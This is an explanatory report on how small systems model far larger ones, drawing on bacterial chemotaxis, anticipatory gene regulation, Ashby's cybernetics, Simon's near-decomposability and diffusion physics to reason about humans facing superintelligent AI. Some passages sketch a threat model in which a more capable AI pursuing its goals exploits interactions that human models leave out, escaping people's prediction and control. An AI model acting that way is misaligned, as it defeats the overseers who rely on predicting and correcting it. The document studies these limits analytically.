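# Reasoning about systems far larger than oneself: bacteria and humans, humans and advanced AI

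## What makes a much larger system hard to reason about

People often have to reason about things larger or more capable than themselves, such as economies, climates and opponents who play better than they do. In a looser sense, so do animals and even single cells, which adjust to surroundings they could never describe. Researchers have studied this problem in economics, philosophy and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have taken it up because some researchers expect superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In this report, the target is the larger, more complex or more capable system, and the modeller is the smaller or weaker side that tries to predict or understand it. "Modelling" covers any internal state that tracks or anticipates the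 world, with or without thought, so even a bacterium can count as a modeller.

A bacterium in the human gut lives on what the person eats. It releases chemicals that affect the person's digestion and possibly hunger, and it may die when the person takes an antibiotic. It has no notion of a person, a meal or a prescription. *What we owe the microbiome*, a short online post, claims that if people create an AI so much more capable than themselves, they become like its gut bacteria. The post offers two options, which are to avoid building such an AI or to fit human conduct to its interests so that it never needs the equivalent of an antibiotic. The post states the comparison in one sentence and gives no argument for it.

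In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, Conitzer thinks it likely that a superintelligent AI would have options that no human could have dreamed of. He cannot give an example, because any option a human author can write down is one a human could conceive. He reasonably argues from ants instead, as others argue from bacteria, because a human reader can see both what the small creature grasps and what it misses. The lack of examples supports neither view, since one would expect it whether or not such options exist. The argument therefore depends on how closely the human position resembles the ant's, and Conitzer grants that the resemblance fails in places, since ants and humans both evolved, whereas people make AI.

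### Four gaps between modeller and target

A bacterium is ignorant of the person around it for more than one reason, and it helps to separate these reasons because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One difficulty is that the modeller cannot sense every relevant part of the system. Ashby (1956) gives an example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A visitor sees a friend's dog rush to a corner and cringe as a car goes past, and cannot understand why until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Neither of them can see whatever trace the accident left in the dog's brain, but the friend can explain the behaviour from knowing the dog's history. Ashby generalises from such cases that when part of a determinate system is hidden, an observer may be able to restore predictability by taking the system's past into account. The observer then has to remember more to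 make up for what they cannot observe.

A reasoner can also run short of memory and computation. Newton's theory covers the motion of a star cluster in principle, and astrophysicists wanted to understand clusters of 20,000 stars. But Ashby remarks that with the methods of 1956, the calculation was already complex for three bodies and took a prohibitive amount of work for half a dozen.

A modeller may also lack the concept that the answer needs. Ashby says physical chemists spent years looking for whatever made the rubber molecule contract, but the molecule has no such property. In a stretched piece of rubber, the molecules jostle one another and force most of them into less than their full length, which shortens the whole piece. Better instruments for studying single molecules would not have helped, because the chemists were looking for a property of the whole in its parts. They eventually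 found the explanation, but some philosophers suspect that there are concepts a given kind of mind can never grasp, a condition they call cognitive closure.

The remaining gap concerns the problems that shaped the modeller. Thinking uses energy, and from this Wolpert (2022) infers in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* that natural selection should leave a species with little more mental ability than its way of life demands. Such a modeller may have sharp senses and a good memory but still apply both to the wrong features of the target, because those features used to matter.

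### Four questions about the target

How much these gaps matter depends on what the modeller is trying to find out, which may be the target's next action, the eventual outcome, what the target is capable of, or what the target wants. People who call a system "unpredictable" are often thinking of only one of these.

In Ashby's account of the star cluster, a beginner asks for the path of every star. A full answer would fill volumes with numerical tables, and the beginner would then discover that he had no use for them. He really wanted to know something like whether the cluster will contract to a ball or spread out into a disc. Topology, a branch of mathematics that deals with overall form, can settle questions of that kind without the tables. Here the eventual outcome is easier to work out than the next movement, and a concept makes up for a shortage of computation.

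Ashby considered the range of possible behaviour the characteristic question of cybernetics. Earlier biologists looked for the energy and chemistry that drive an egg cell's growth into a rabbit. Ashby took growth for granted and asked why the egg becomes a rabbit rather than a dog or a fish. Answering that requires describing a wider set of possibilities than what actually happens, which is easy enough for eggs. When the system is more inventive than the modeller, the range of possible behaviour may be the hardest of the four questions, and it is the one Conitzer's difficulty concerns. Vinge's principle is that one cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do in a domain without being equally capable there. It applies to the question of what the agent will do next and leaves the other questions open.

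Some targets, such as star clusters, have no wants. When a target does have wants, superior ability does not make them easy to identify. *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* casts the reader as the AI. The reader puts some *E. coli* under a microscope, picks out four or five cells, and tries to satisfy those cells' values by whatever method they favour for aligning AI with human values. The post argues that the obvious answer, that the cells want to reproduce as fast as possible, confuses evolution's goals with those of the cells it produced. It is doubtful that bacteria have values in any serious sense, but the exercise shows that the larger side can struggle to understand the smaller one too.

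### Counting states

The shortage of memory is the only gap that can be calculated exactly. A memory of *n* bits has at most 2ⁿ different states, so a modeller with *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ conditions of the world at any one time. A modeller with 10 bits has 1,024 states, while a target with 40 bits has about 1.1 trillion, so each state of the modeller has to represent an average of 2³⁰ states of the target, or about 1.07 billion. Every bit added to the modeller halves that figure, but even with 30 bits, each of its states would have to represent about a thousand of the target's. A 40-bit target is also very small, since a computer ordinarily uses 40 bits to store five letters of text.

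A modeller cannot get around this limit by being clever, because it follows from counting alone. A small modeller must use a coarse model, meaning one that lumps many states of the target together and keeps only a few of its regularities. But a coarse model can still predict well. The rule that an even number times any whole number is even, while odd times odd is odd, uses only one bit of information about each number, and it never fails. Ashby describes such knowledge as partial and yet complete within itself.

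He also shows that prediction depends on which states an observer lumps together. Consider a machine with five states, in which *a* leads to *e*, *c* leads to *a*, *d* leads to *b*, and *b* and *e* never change. Suppose one observer cannot tell *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*. She sees three states and can predict every step: *a*/*d* always leads to *b*/*e*, which never changes, and *c* always leads to *a*/*d*. A second observer lumps *a*, *b* and *c* together, and *d* with *e*. The machine looks erratic to him because it sometimes leaves the larger lump and sometimes stays, depending on a difference he has ignored. He could have predicted every step with two states if he had lumped together everything except *c*, so the problem is his choice of lumps rather than their number. The fewer states a modeller has, the more it must ignore, but whether it can still predict the target depends on how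 the target behaves.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Modellers usually want to control outcomes as well as predict them. A cell has to keep its chemistry within bounds, and a government its currency, whatever the surrounding system does. Ashby derived his law of requisite variety, which is about this kind of control, from a game played on a table. One player, D, represents disturbances from the world and picks a row. The other, R, represents the regulator and picks a column after seeing D's choice. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R tries to make the outcomes vary as little as possible.

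Assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that R cannot get by with a single fixed reply. If R wants the same outcome in a second row, it must then move to a new column, and to another new one for a third row. With three columns R has used them all after three rows, and the fourth row brings in an outcome of a new kind. With nine rows and three columns R cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than nine divided by three, that is, three kinds. Ashby measures variety by logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

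V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby wrote that "variety can destroy variety", meaning that only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce the variation that disturbances cause. A regulator with 10 bits of variety in its responses, facing disturbances with 40 bits, leaves at least 30 bits of variation in the result.

A regulator must also find out what disturbance has occurred, so its power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He receives intelligence through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. They can send him only 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's manoeuvres can vary by ten million, so he cannot counter every manoeuvre correctly.

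He may still win the battle. The law rules out complete regulation only under a stated condition, which real situations often fail to meet. In another exercise, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. One drinks only sherry or wine, one only gin or brandy, and one only red wine, brandy or sherry. Their tastes overlap, so gin and sherry are enough for all three. Passive protection also helps. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing, without the tortoise having to vary its response. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on the principle, accordingly subtracts a further term *K* for such buffering from the right-hand side of the formula. A small system therefore has to match only the variety that reaches the few things it must protect, which may be a minute fraction of everything the large system can do. The law also has no bearing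 on understanding, since R needs only the right reply to each of D's moves and can have it without knowing why D makes them.

### Why coarse models often work

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic reason for thinking that useful lumps are usually available. Many large systems consist of parts within parts, with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between parts. Simon calls such systems nearly decomposable. If every part of a system affected every other part about equally, leaving anything out of a model would immediately make its predictions wrong.

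Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, though not perfectly, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. Every cubicle has a thermometer, and the readings differ widely at first. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ considerably. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon generalizes that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the entire building changes. With ten rooms of twenty cubicles each, an observer can ignore 190 of the 200 readings and lose very little information.

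In this example, a modeller inside the target, with one thermometer in one cubicle, soon has a good measurement of the whole room, because the temperature evens out across the cubicles. But the modeller learns almost nothing about the other rooms for days.

Simon concedes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he holds that such systems are common in nature because they are the ones that have had time to form. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. One assembles the parts in stable groups of ten, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon warns against taking the figure seriously for biology, but he seems right that things that grow by stages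 tend to end up with parts that hold together by themselves.

Simon also raises the possibility that the world looks nearly decomposable because people fail to notice whatever is not. If important systems exist that are complex without this layered structure, he writes, they may "escape our observation and our understanding". He thinks the evolutionary explanation is at least half the truth and leaves the rest open. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds a difficulty missing from the 1962 paper, causal non-linearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes. Heat that leaks through a wall averages out, but in other systems a small leak between parts can grow until it dominates. A single measurement for each part, like one thermometer per room, will then mislead.

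### Larger, more complex, more capable

Talk of "larger" systems tends to conflate three properties. One is size, which for a modeller is the number of parts or distinguishable states and has little to do with physical bulk. Ashby calls the sun and earth together a "small" system because an astronomer needs only twelve numbers to track them. The count also depends on who is counting and why. A family of five has five parts for one purpose and more than 10²⁸ atoms for another. Ashby therefore calls a system "very large" only in relation to a particular observer, when it exceeds that observer's resources.

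Simon roughly defines a complex system as one with a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way. The behaviour of such a system is difficult to infer, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws they follow. A diamond has an enormous number of atoms but is not complex in this sense, because the same arrangement of atoms repeats throughout.

Capability is success at tasks, so a more capable system achieves a wanted result more reliably or in a wider range of circumstances. Capability can vary independently of size and complexity, mainly because it presupposes a task and they do not. A star cluster's behavior may be impossible to calculate even though the cluster is not good at anything. Wolpert points out that digital computers are far simpler than a human brain, yet outperform it at a great many computations.

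Size, complexity and capability each make a system hard to model in a different way. Size strains the modeller's memory, and complexity strains its computation. Capability adds another difficulty, because a coarse model leaves out interactions that are usually weak, and an agent pursuing its goals may seek out exactly those interactions. A person exceeds a gut bacterium in all three respects, so the comparison alone cannot show which of them prevents the bacterium from understanding the person. A claim that an AI is more capable than its modeller also has to specify a domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale along which machines advance past people. They expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes to mix superhuman insight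 and surprising errors within a single domain.

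## What a bacterium can register about the person it lives in

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, finds food by swimming, though it senses very little. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, which biologists call a run. Then it tumbles, ends up facing a largely random direction, and runs again. It can change how soon it tumbles, but it cannot steer. By running a little longer when food is becoming more concentrated, it drifts towards the food, even though many individual runs take it the wrong way. Biologists call this chemotaxis, meaning movement guided by chemicals.

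The guidance comes from receptors in the cell's membrane, which bind molecules of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate. The receptors control an enzyme called CheA, and the more active the enzyme is, the sooner the cell tumbles. When more attractant binds, CheA's activity falls within about a twentieth of a second, and the run tends to continue. Over the next ten seconds or so, the activity climbs back to its old level, even if the attractant stays plentiful. This slow recovery serves as a memory, because it makes the enzyme's activity depend on how the present concentration compares with that of a few seconds earlier. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that the cell compares concentrations over time because it is too small to detect a reliable difference between its two ends before random jostling turns it round.

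### A hundredth of a bit per second

To know before every tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling, a cell would need one bit of information per run, or about one bit per second. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, set out to measure how much a cell really gets and how well it uses it. They began with theory. If a cell that swims by runs and tumbles receives information at a rate *I*, in bits per second, its average speed *v* up a shallow gradient cannot exceed a certain limit:

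v ≤ F × v₀ × √(I × ln 2 / 12D)

Here *v₀* is the cell's speed during a run, and *D* measures how quickly jostling turns it off course. *F* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the cell's tumbling habits, and was 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell with a hundredth of the information can still climb at a tenth of the speed. It needs only a slight bias in its tumbling, which adds up over many runs. According to the formula, a cell getting 0.01 bits per second can climb at about 6% of its running speed.

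The team then stuck cells to glass, raised and lowered the attractant around them by 10%, ten times each way, and recorded the enzyme's response with single-cell FRET, a technique that uses fluorescent labels to show how strongly two proteins inside a cell are interacting. They used the same technique in constant conditions to measure how much the enzyme's activity varies on its own. They also filmed free-swimming cells to determine the changes in concentration that a cell meets through its own movement. From these measurements, Mattingly and colleagues calculated that a cell acquires 0.22 bits per second per mm⁻² of squared gradient steepness, with a standard error of 0.03. They also filmed cells climbing real gradients to see how the cells used the information.

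In a gradient with a steepness of 0.2 per millimetre, the concentration rises by about 22% over each millimetre. A cell there gathers about 0.009 bits of information per second (0.22 × 0.2²), so it needs nearly two minutes to gather one bit, during which it makes roughly a hundred runs. If it swims straight up the gradient for a second, it covers about 23 thousandths of a millimetre, and the concentration rises by less than half a percent. Yet the measured trend puts its drift up the gradient at about 0.86 thousandths of a millimetre per second, compared with the maximum of about 1.3 that the formula allows. Overall, the cells climbed at 66% of the maximum speed their information allowed.

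This efficiency describes only how well the bacterium uses information that has already reached the enzyme. The team told Fadelli (2022), in an interview for *Information processing constrains how E. coli bacteria navigate chemical gradients*, that they had not yet asked how much information a perfect sensor could obtain. Attractant molecules strike the cell at random, so even a perfect count of them gives an uncertain estimate of the concentration. Biologists widely believed that bacteria came close to this physical limit on accuracy.

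In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025, first posted in 2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues found that this belief was wrong. They repeated the measurements with aspartate at three background concentrations. In shallow gradients, the cells encoded about 1% of the information that the arriving molecules carried, and 1.4% at the best of the three concentrations. Noise in the cells' own signalling obscured the rest. Even cells at the 95th percentile, which come about five times closer to the physical limit, remain far from it. Multiplying the earlier 0.009 bits by a hundred does not give that limit, because the later study counts only information about the present change in concentration, while the earlier figure also includes information about past changes.

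The loss may do the bacterium little harm. Endres reports that in simulations, an ideal cell that used all the information in the arriving molecules climbed only a few times faster than a real one. He also cites earlier work in which chemotaxis hardly varied across a wide range of noise levels, though he would like to see independent simulations of the cell's biochemistry before settling the matter. The loss makes no difference to what the cell can register about the person, because even a perfect sensor would only measure the nearby aspartate more accurately and would give the cell no information about the meal it came from.

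### Warmth as a sign of what comes next

Chemotaxis works over seconds, but some changes that a mammal's body imposes on a bacterium take minutes or hours. *E. coli* travels between the outside world and the guts of mammals. On the way in, it warms up in the mouth, then loses its oxygen supply as it passes into the gut. A cell that waited for the oxygen to run out before changing its metabolism would waste resources and adapt late. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, suspected that the cell uses warmth as an early sign that oxygen will run out.

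They first used a computer simulation to see whether networks of genes and proteins could evolve this kind of anticipation. Simulated cells competed for food that arrived some time after certain signals. Making the protein that harvested the food took a lot of energy, so a cell could not gain by making it all the time. In one difficult environment, food followed either of two signals alone but never both together. Random mutation and selection still produced cells that made the protein at the right times. The fittest network had 31 links between its components, 11 of them essential to the behaviour. This kind of anticipation evidently does not require a nervous system, although a simulation cannot show that real bacteria do it.

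To test whether *E. coli* treats warmth as a sign of the gut, Tagkopoulos and colleagues grew it in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately. If it does, warming alone should make the cells respond as though they were losing oxygen. The researchers warmed some cultures from 25 to 37 degrees Celsius, cut the oxygen in others, and compared the changes in gene activity across the genome. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.39. Ultraviolet light and a change in salt balance, which have nothing to do with entering a gut, gave correlations with oxygen loss of only −0.06 and 0.11. The 0.39 correlation is modest, meaning the two responses share about 15% of their variation, but the shared part included the genes most relevant to the hypothesis. The warmed cells turned down their machinery for using oxygen even though they had plenty of it.

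To test whether the cell's chemistry alone ties the two responses together, regardless of life in the gut, the researchers bred *E. coli* in reversed conditions, where oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. An ordinary cell grows poorly there because it shuts down its oxygen machinery shortly before oxygen becomes plentiful. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase sped up by more than half. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation with the low-oxygen response was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. After 44 minutes, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.06. Selection could therefore undo the link quickly.

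This is good evidence that the link reflects a pattern in the bacterium's past surroundings, but weaker evidence about which pattern. Tagkopoulos and colleagues concede that some unknown feature of life in the wild could be responsible. One of their findings also doesn't fit well with anticipation. A drop in oxygen switched on genes for coping with heat, even though a bacterium entering a gut meets the heat first. They suggest that the cell also uses events that occur together to confirm where it is.

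### Other early responses, and what they cost

Sugars in the gut also arrive in a regular order. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) describes experiments in which *E. coli* exposed to lactose began to switch on genes for digesting maltose, which it normally encounters later. Maltose did not switch on the lactose genes. This fits a response that follows the order in which the sugars arrive. After 500 generations in which maltose did not follow lactose, lactose no longer switched on the maltose genes, but the cells could still digest maltose when it arrived.

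Bile can serve as a sign too, because it is abundant in the small intestine, where the body keeps iron out of reach. *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections* (Brunke and Hube, 2014) reports that one dangerous strain of *E. coli* responds to bile by switching on genes for gathering iron, whatever the iron level at that moment. The paper also describes how cholera bacteria, late in an infection, switch on genes for digesting chitin, the material of crustacean shells. These genes appear to be useless inside a person but should help the bacteria once they are back in water.

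Such cases might be lucky finds, so a broader survey is useful. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* (Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos, 2022) covers seven nutrients whose concentrations vary along the intestine. The researchers worked out which genes each nutrient should switch on if the bacterium anticipates the next one, and about 67% of these predictions matched what the cells did. This result is suggestive but not decisive, partly because the researchers had to infer some nutrient concentrations from enzymes, which makes the map of nutrients uncertain.

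In one of the mismatches, galactose suppresses the maltose genes. It would be expected to switch them on, because galactose is most plentiful near the start of the intestine and maltose near the end. Rai and colleagues produced mutants in which galactose did switch them on, which shows that the link could easily have evolved. The mutants were 12 to 20% less fit than ordinary cells, even when maltose arrived an hour after the galactose, apparently because the burden of preparing for maltose outweighed the benefit.

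Yeast is not a bacterium, but it faces the same choice. In *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015) found that some strains switch on their galactose genes up to four hours before their glucose runs out. These strains change over with little or no pause in growth, but they grow more slowly while the glucose lasts. What a microbe anticipates therefore depends on whether preparing was worthwhile in the past, as well as on what there was to anticipate. This fits Wolpert's point about the resources that thinking uses.

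### What the model leaves out

The link between warmth and low oxygen is about the closest thing *E. coli* has to a model of a mammal, and it is very coarse. Warming to 37 degrees prompts the cell to prepare for low oxygen, whether the heat comes from a person's mouth, a calf's mouth or a heated flask. The link represents a sequence of conditions, which is often all the cell needs to grow, but not the person in whom they occur. The counting argument shows that a cell must ignore nearly everything that happens in a body, but not which information it keeps. Selection determined that by favouring cells whose responses happened to suit the conditions that came next.

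The model also leaves out why warmth comes before low oxygen, which explains how it fails. People know the sequence holds because a warm animal has swallowed the bacterium, so they would not expect it to hold in a laboratory flask. A cell has only the sequence and cannot tell when the reason for it applies. In the 2008 experiment, which reversed the pattern, an ordinary cell would make the same mistake every time it was warmed. The population corrected the mistake only because mutants that made it less often outgrew the rest.

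Philosophers have long discussed an example of the same failure in a single organism. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* describes marine bacteria that die in oxygen and carry tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point them towards magnetic north, which leads them away from the oxygen-rich surface. Southern bacteria have magnets that point them south, with the same result. If someone moved a southern bacterium to northern waters, its magnet would lead it to its death. The magnet would still work as well as before, but the relation between the magnetic field and the oxygen would have changed, and the bacterium does not track that relation.

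Bacteria can adapt to a limited extent within a lifetime. Lyon describes an experiment in which *E. coli* that had once run short of phosphate responded faster to a second shortage, probably because the first had left the cells with more of the proteins that detect it. In *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure of a changing environment*, Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021) use a mathematical model to show that a small change to a common type of regulatory circuit would let a cell learn some of the statistics of its surroundings without relying on evolution. Such a cell could detect that conditions had begun to vary in a new way, but it would still have no access to the cause.

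A gut bacterium's ignorance of the person it lives in is especially dangerous when that person takes an antibiotic. The person may take it for an infected tooth, on a dentist's advice, and neither the infection nor the advice need have changed anything in the gut beforehand. The bacterium could track the local chemistry perfectly and still have no warning before the drug arrived.

### Whether any of this is reasoning

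Lyon would reject at least part of the objection that bacteria do not reason at all and so cannot usefully be compared with people who face advanced AI. She starts from a definition in comparative psychology, on which cognition covers the mechanisms animals use to take in, process, store and respond to information about their surroundings. Only the word "animals" excludes bacteria from that definition. She lists eight capacities that well-studied bacteria seem to have, including memory, learning and anticipation, and argues that scientists readily treat the same capacities as cognitive in animals more like themselves. She also points out that biologists study respiration wherever they find it, without asking whether the bacterial version is similar enough to ours, and sees no good reason to treat cognition differently.

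The philosopher John Wilkins had already answered an earlier version of her view in *Do bacteria think?* (2007), a post on his blog Evolving Thoughts. He imagines that someone discovers ants whose activity formally resembles baseball. Calling it "ant baseball" does no harm, but it would be a mistake to infer what the ants are doing from the official rules of baseball. Wilkins thinks that talk of bacterial cognition invites the same mistake, and that biologists would lose nothing by describing what bacteria do in plainer words.

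More recent critics add evidence about how the cells work. *Cell consciousness* notes that many bacterial responses depend on simple two-step chemical pathways, and that most of a bacterium's sensory pathways operate independently, with no common process that makes decisions. This is evidence against the idea that a cell weighs up its whole situation, but it is weaker evidence in the case of chemotaxis, where thousands of receptors feed a shared response. *Grounding cognition*, which connects such control mechanisms with decision-making, observes that the chemotaxis system also responds to the cell's energy supply and to the presence of other bacteria. The dispute continues, and Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025) argue for bacterial decision-making in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*.

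Much of the disagreement is about what one can infer from the word "cognition", and Wilkins has the stronger argument on that point. Lyon distinguishes a broad, biological sense of each capacity from a narrow, human one. Anticipation in the broad sense is a change in behaviour based on an expectation that if one thing is happening, another should follow, and *E. coli* plausibly meets that standard when it responds to warming. The narrow sense involves planning, and expectations that the agent may be able to make explicit. None of the experiments shows either of these in bacteria. So Lyon's case, even if accepted in full, does not show that bacteria reason about their hosts as people reason about machines.

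If Wilkins is right, much of the analogy still holds. The information rates are still valid, because they measure a statistical relation between a chemical concentration and an enzyme's activity, and that relation is the same whatever one calls it. A tiny system can still do well by tracking a few regularities of an enormous one. Its success doesn't show how much it has left out, and it may fail badly when a regularity breaks. These claims are about prediction and don't require the bacterium to think.

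A bacterium does not try to understand a person, so the analogy is no evidence that understanding fails once a system is large or capable enough. People, unlike bacteria, can ask what causes a pattern and test their answers. Tagkopoulos and colleagues guessed why warmth might lead to a low-oxygen response, then tested the guess by setting up an environment in which that reason no longer held. People who deal with an advanced AI could still make the bacterium's mistake if they come to rely on regularities in its behaviour without finding out what produces them.

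## How the problems change with size

*E. coli*'s response to warmth fails when the conditions around the cell change. Other rules that hold for a body of one size fail for a body of a different size. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, in *On Being the Right Size* (1926), imagines a giant sixty feet tall, ten times the height of a man. The giant is also ten times as wide and ten times as thick, so he weighs a thousand times as much. But the cross-sections of his bones are only a hundred times larger, so each square inch of bone carries ten times the load. A human thigh bone breaks under about ten times a person's weight, so the giant would break his legs whenever he took a step.

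The same relation between surface and volume protects small animals when they fall. Air resistance depends on surface, and an animal a tenth as long has a thousandth of the weight but a hundredth of the surface. A mouse can drop down a thousand-yard mine shaft and walk away if the ground is fairly soft, while the same fall would kill a rat. Getting wet, however, burdens small animals more. The film of water on a person getting out of a bath weighs about a pound, but a wet mouse carries roughly its own weight in water, and a wet fly many times its own weight. A fly can therefore ignore heights but has to avoid water, and a person who followed the same rules would soon die in a fall.

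### Swimming without coasting

Bacteria are so small that the physics of swimming is different for them. Physicists describe the difference with the Reynolds number, which compares inertia, the tendency of moving matter to keep moving, with viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. For a body of length *L* moving at speed *v* through a fluid of density ρ and viscosity η, it is

Re = ρvL / η

Inertia dominates when the Reynolds number is large, and viscosity dominates when it is far below 1. *Life at Low Reynolds Number* (Purcell, 1977) gives values of about 10,000 for a human swimmer, 100 for a guppy, and between 0.00001 and 0.0001 for a bacterium. The human figure is on the low side, since a metre-long body moving through water at a metre per second has a Reynolds number of about a million.

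Datta (2024), in *Life at low Reynolds number isn't such a drag*, calculates how far a swimmer coasts after it stops swimming. A person coasts for about one body length, or a metre. The drag on a bacterium comes almost entirely from viscosity, and the cell has too little mass to keep moving against it. Its coasting distance is about *mv*/η*L*, where *m* is its mass. For *E. coli*, this is a hundred-thousandth of the cell's length, or a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. Purcell calculates that the cell takes about 0.6 millionths of a second to slow down.

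Inertia is negligible for a bacterium, so its movement depends only on the forces acting on it at that moment, and some familiar ways of swimming don't work. A scallop swims by opening its shell slowly and snapping it shut, and it makes progress because the fast movement carries it farther than the slow one. Without inertia, speed makes no difference to the distance covered, so a scallop the size of a bacterium would return to where it started each time it closed its shell. *E. coli* avoids this problem by turning helical filaments like corkscrews, a movement that never retraces its path.

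Purcell knew the equations, but he was wrong about which problems these cells have. He admits that his training as a physicist led him to assume that a bacterium swims to scoop up more food. He then calculated that a cell would have to swim about twenty times as fast as it can to collect even 10% more. Over such short distances, diffusion, the random wandering of molecules, brings food to the cell faster than the cell could fetch it. Swimming helps only by taking the cell to a richer place, as in chemotaxis. He also worried that the corkscrew turns only about 1% of the motor's work into forward motion, until he realised that swimming uses a small fraction of the cell's energy.

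### A proof that people must starve

Because diffusing molecules wander at random, the time they need grows with the square of the distance. A molecule with diffusion coefficient *D* typically takes a time *t* to travel a distance *x*, where

t = x² / 2D

Oxford University Press's *Calculating Half-Times of Diffusion* gives a diffusion coefficient of about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for a small molecule such as glucose. With that coefficient, glucose takes half a millisecond to diffuse one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre, about the length of a bacterium), about 14 hours to diffuse a centimetre, and 16 years to diffuse a metre. Oxygen's coefficient is roughly twice as large, according to PhysiologyWeb, which only halves the times.

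Suppose a bacterium could do physics and wondered whether an animal a metre wide could exist. It might argue like this:

1. Every cell needs a regular supply of food and dies without it.
2. Food spreads through water by diffusion, and needs a time of x²/2D to travel a distance x.
3. The middle of a body a metre wide is half a metre from the outside, so food takes about four years to get there.
4. Stirring the water does not help, because diffusion is faster than any current a cell can make.
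5. A body a metre wide must therefore starve.

The arithmetic and the claims about diffusion are correct. Even the fourth step is true at the size where the bacterium could test it. A current of 30 micrometres per second, about a bacterium's swimming speed, takes 33 milliseconds to carry food one micrometre, while diffusion takes half a millisecond. But over half a metre, the same current takes less than five hours, while diffusion takes four years.

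A large animal has a heart that pumps blood through its body. In mammals, according to PhysiologyWeb, no cell is more than about ten micrometres from a capillary. Diffusion has to cover only that last stretch, which takes about a twentieth of a second. The bacterium has no heart and has never come across one. It has shown that food cannot reach the middle of a large body by diffusion, but it wrongly concludes that food cannot get there at all, because it assumes that food can move only in the ways it moves in a bacterium.

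Diffusion limits the size of animals that rely on it. Insects take in air through fine tubes, and oxygen moves through the narrowest branches by diffusion. Haldane says this is why hardly any insects are much more than half an inch thick, whereas land crabs, which have a similar body plan but carry oxygen in their blood, grow far larger.

Some bacteria avoid the limit without any circulation. *How much territory can a single E. coli cell control?* (El-Hajj and Newman, 2015) cites an estimate that a cell relying only on diffusion could be at most 300 micrometres across. *Thiomargarita namibiensis*, a seabed bacterium, reaches 750 micrometres. A store of liquid fills about 98% of the cell, and the living material forms a thin shell around it. *Why are bacteria different from eukaryotes?* gives the shell's thickness as less than two micrometres. Molecules inside the shell still move by diffusion,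 but only over short distances.

People have made the bacterium's mistake with almost the same mathematics. In the nineteenth century, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from the way it cools. Heat diffuses through solid rock, so the longer a planet has been cooling from the outside, the less steeply its temperature rises with depth. Kelvin measured that steepness and estimated that the Earth was between 24 million and 400 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) shows that the same calculation with modern values still gives an age below 100 million years, so his measurements did not cause the error.

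John Perry, one of Kelvin's former assistants, found the fault and published it in 1895. If the deep interior can flow, it carries heat upwards much faster than diffusion does. With 50 kilometres of solid rock on top of a flowing interior, the measured temperatures fit any age up to two or three billion years. Kelvin had a reason to reject this, since the tides showed much of the interior was as rigid as steel. But he also liked to show visitors a slab of shoemaker's wax that seemed solid, though bullets placed on it sank through within a year. Perry reminded him of the wax, but Kelvin missed the point. Adding heat from radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation would have made almost no difference, although many people think he went wrong because he did not know about it.

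The evidence against Kelvin's calculation came from outside it, in rocks that seemed to need far more time than it allowed, just as the existence of people refutes the bacterium's proof that they must starve. Checking the steps more carefully would not have helped either of them. A modeller reasoning about something that does not exist yet has no such evidence, and can only ask whether its argument rules out every means or just the familiar ones. The counting argument about memory passes this test because it applies to any modeller with *n* bits, however it is built.

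### When individuals become parts

A body with a heart needs many kinds of cell, all descended from cells that once lived alone. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called changes like this major transitions in evolution. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, one of the features they used in 1995 to define a transition is that things that could replicate on their own before it can replicate only as parts of a larger unit afterwards. The complex cells of animals and plants, for example, probably began when a bacterium joined a host from another group of microbes, the archaea. The original list of eight transitions also included the change from primate societies to human societies with language. Critics objected that this change doesn't fit, because people did not merge into a larger individual.

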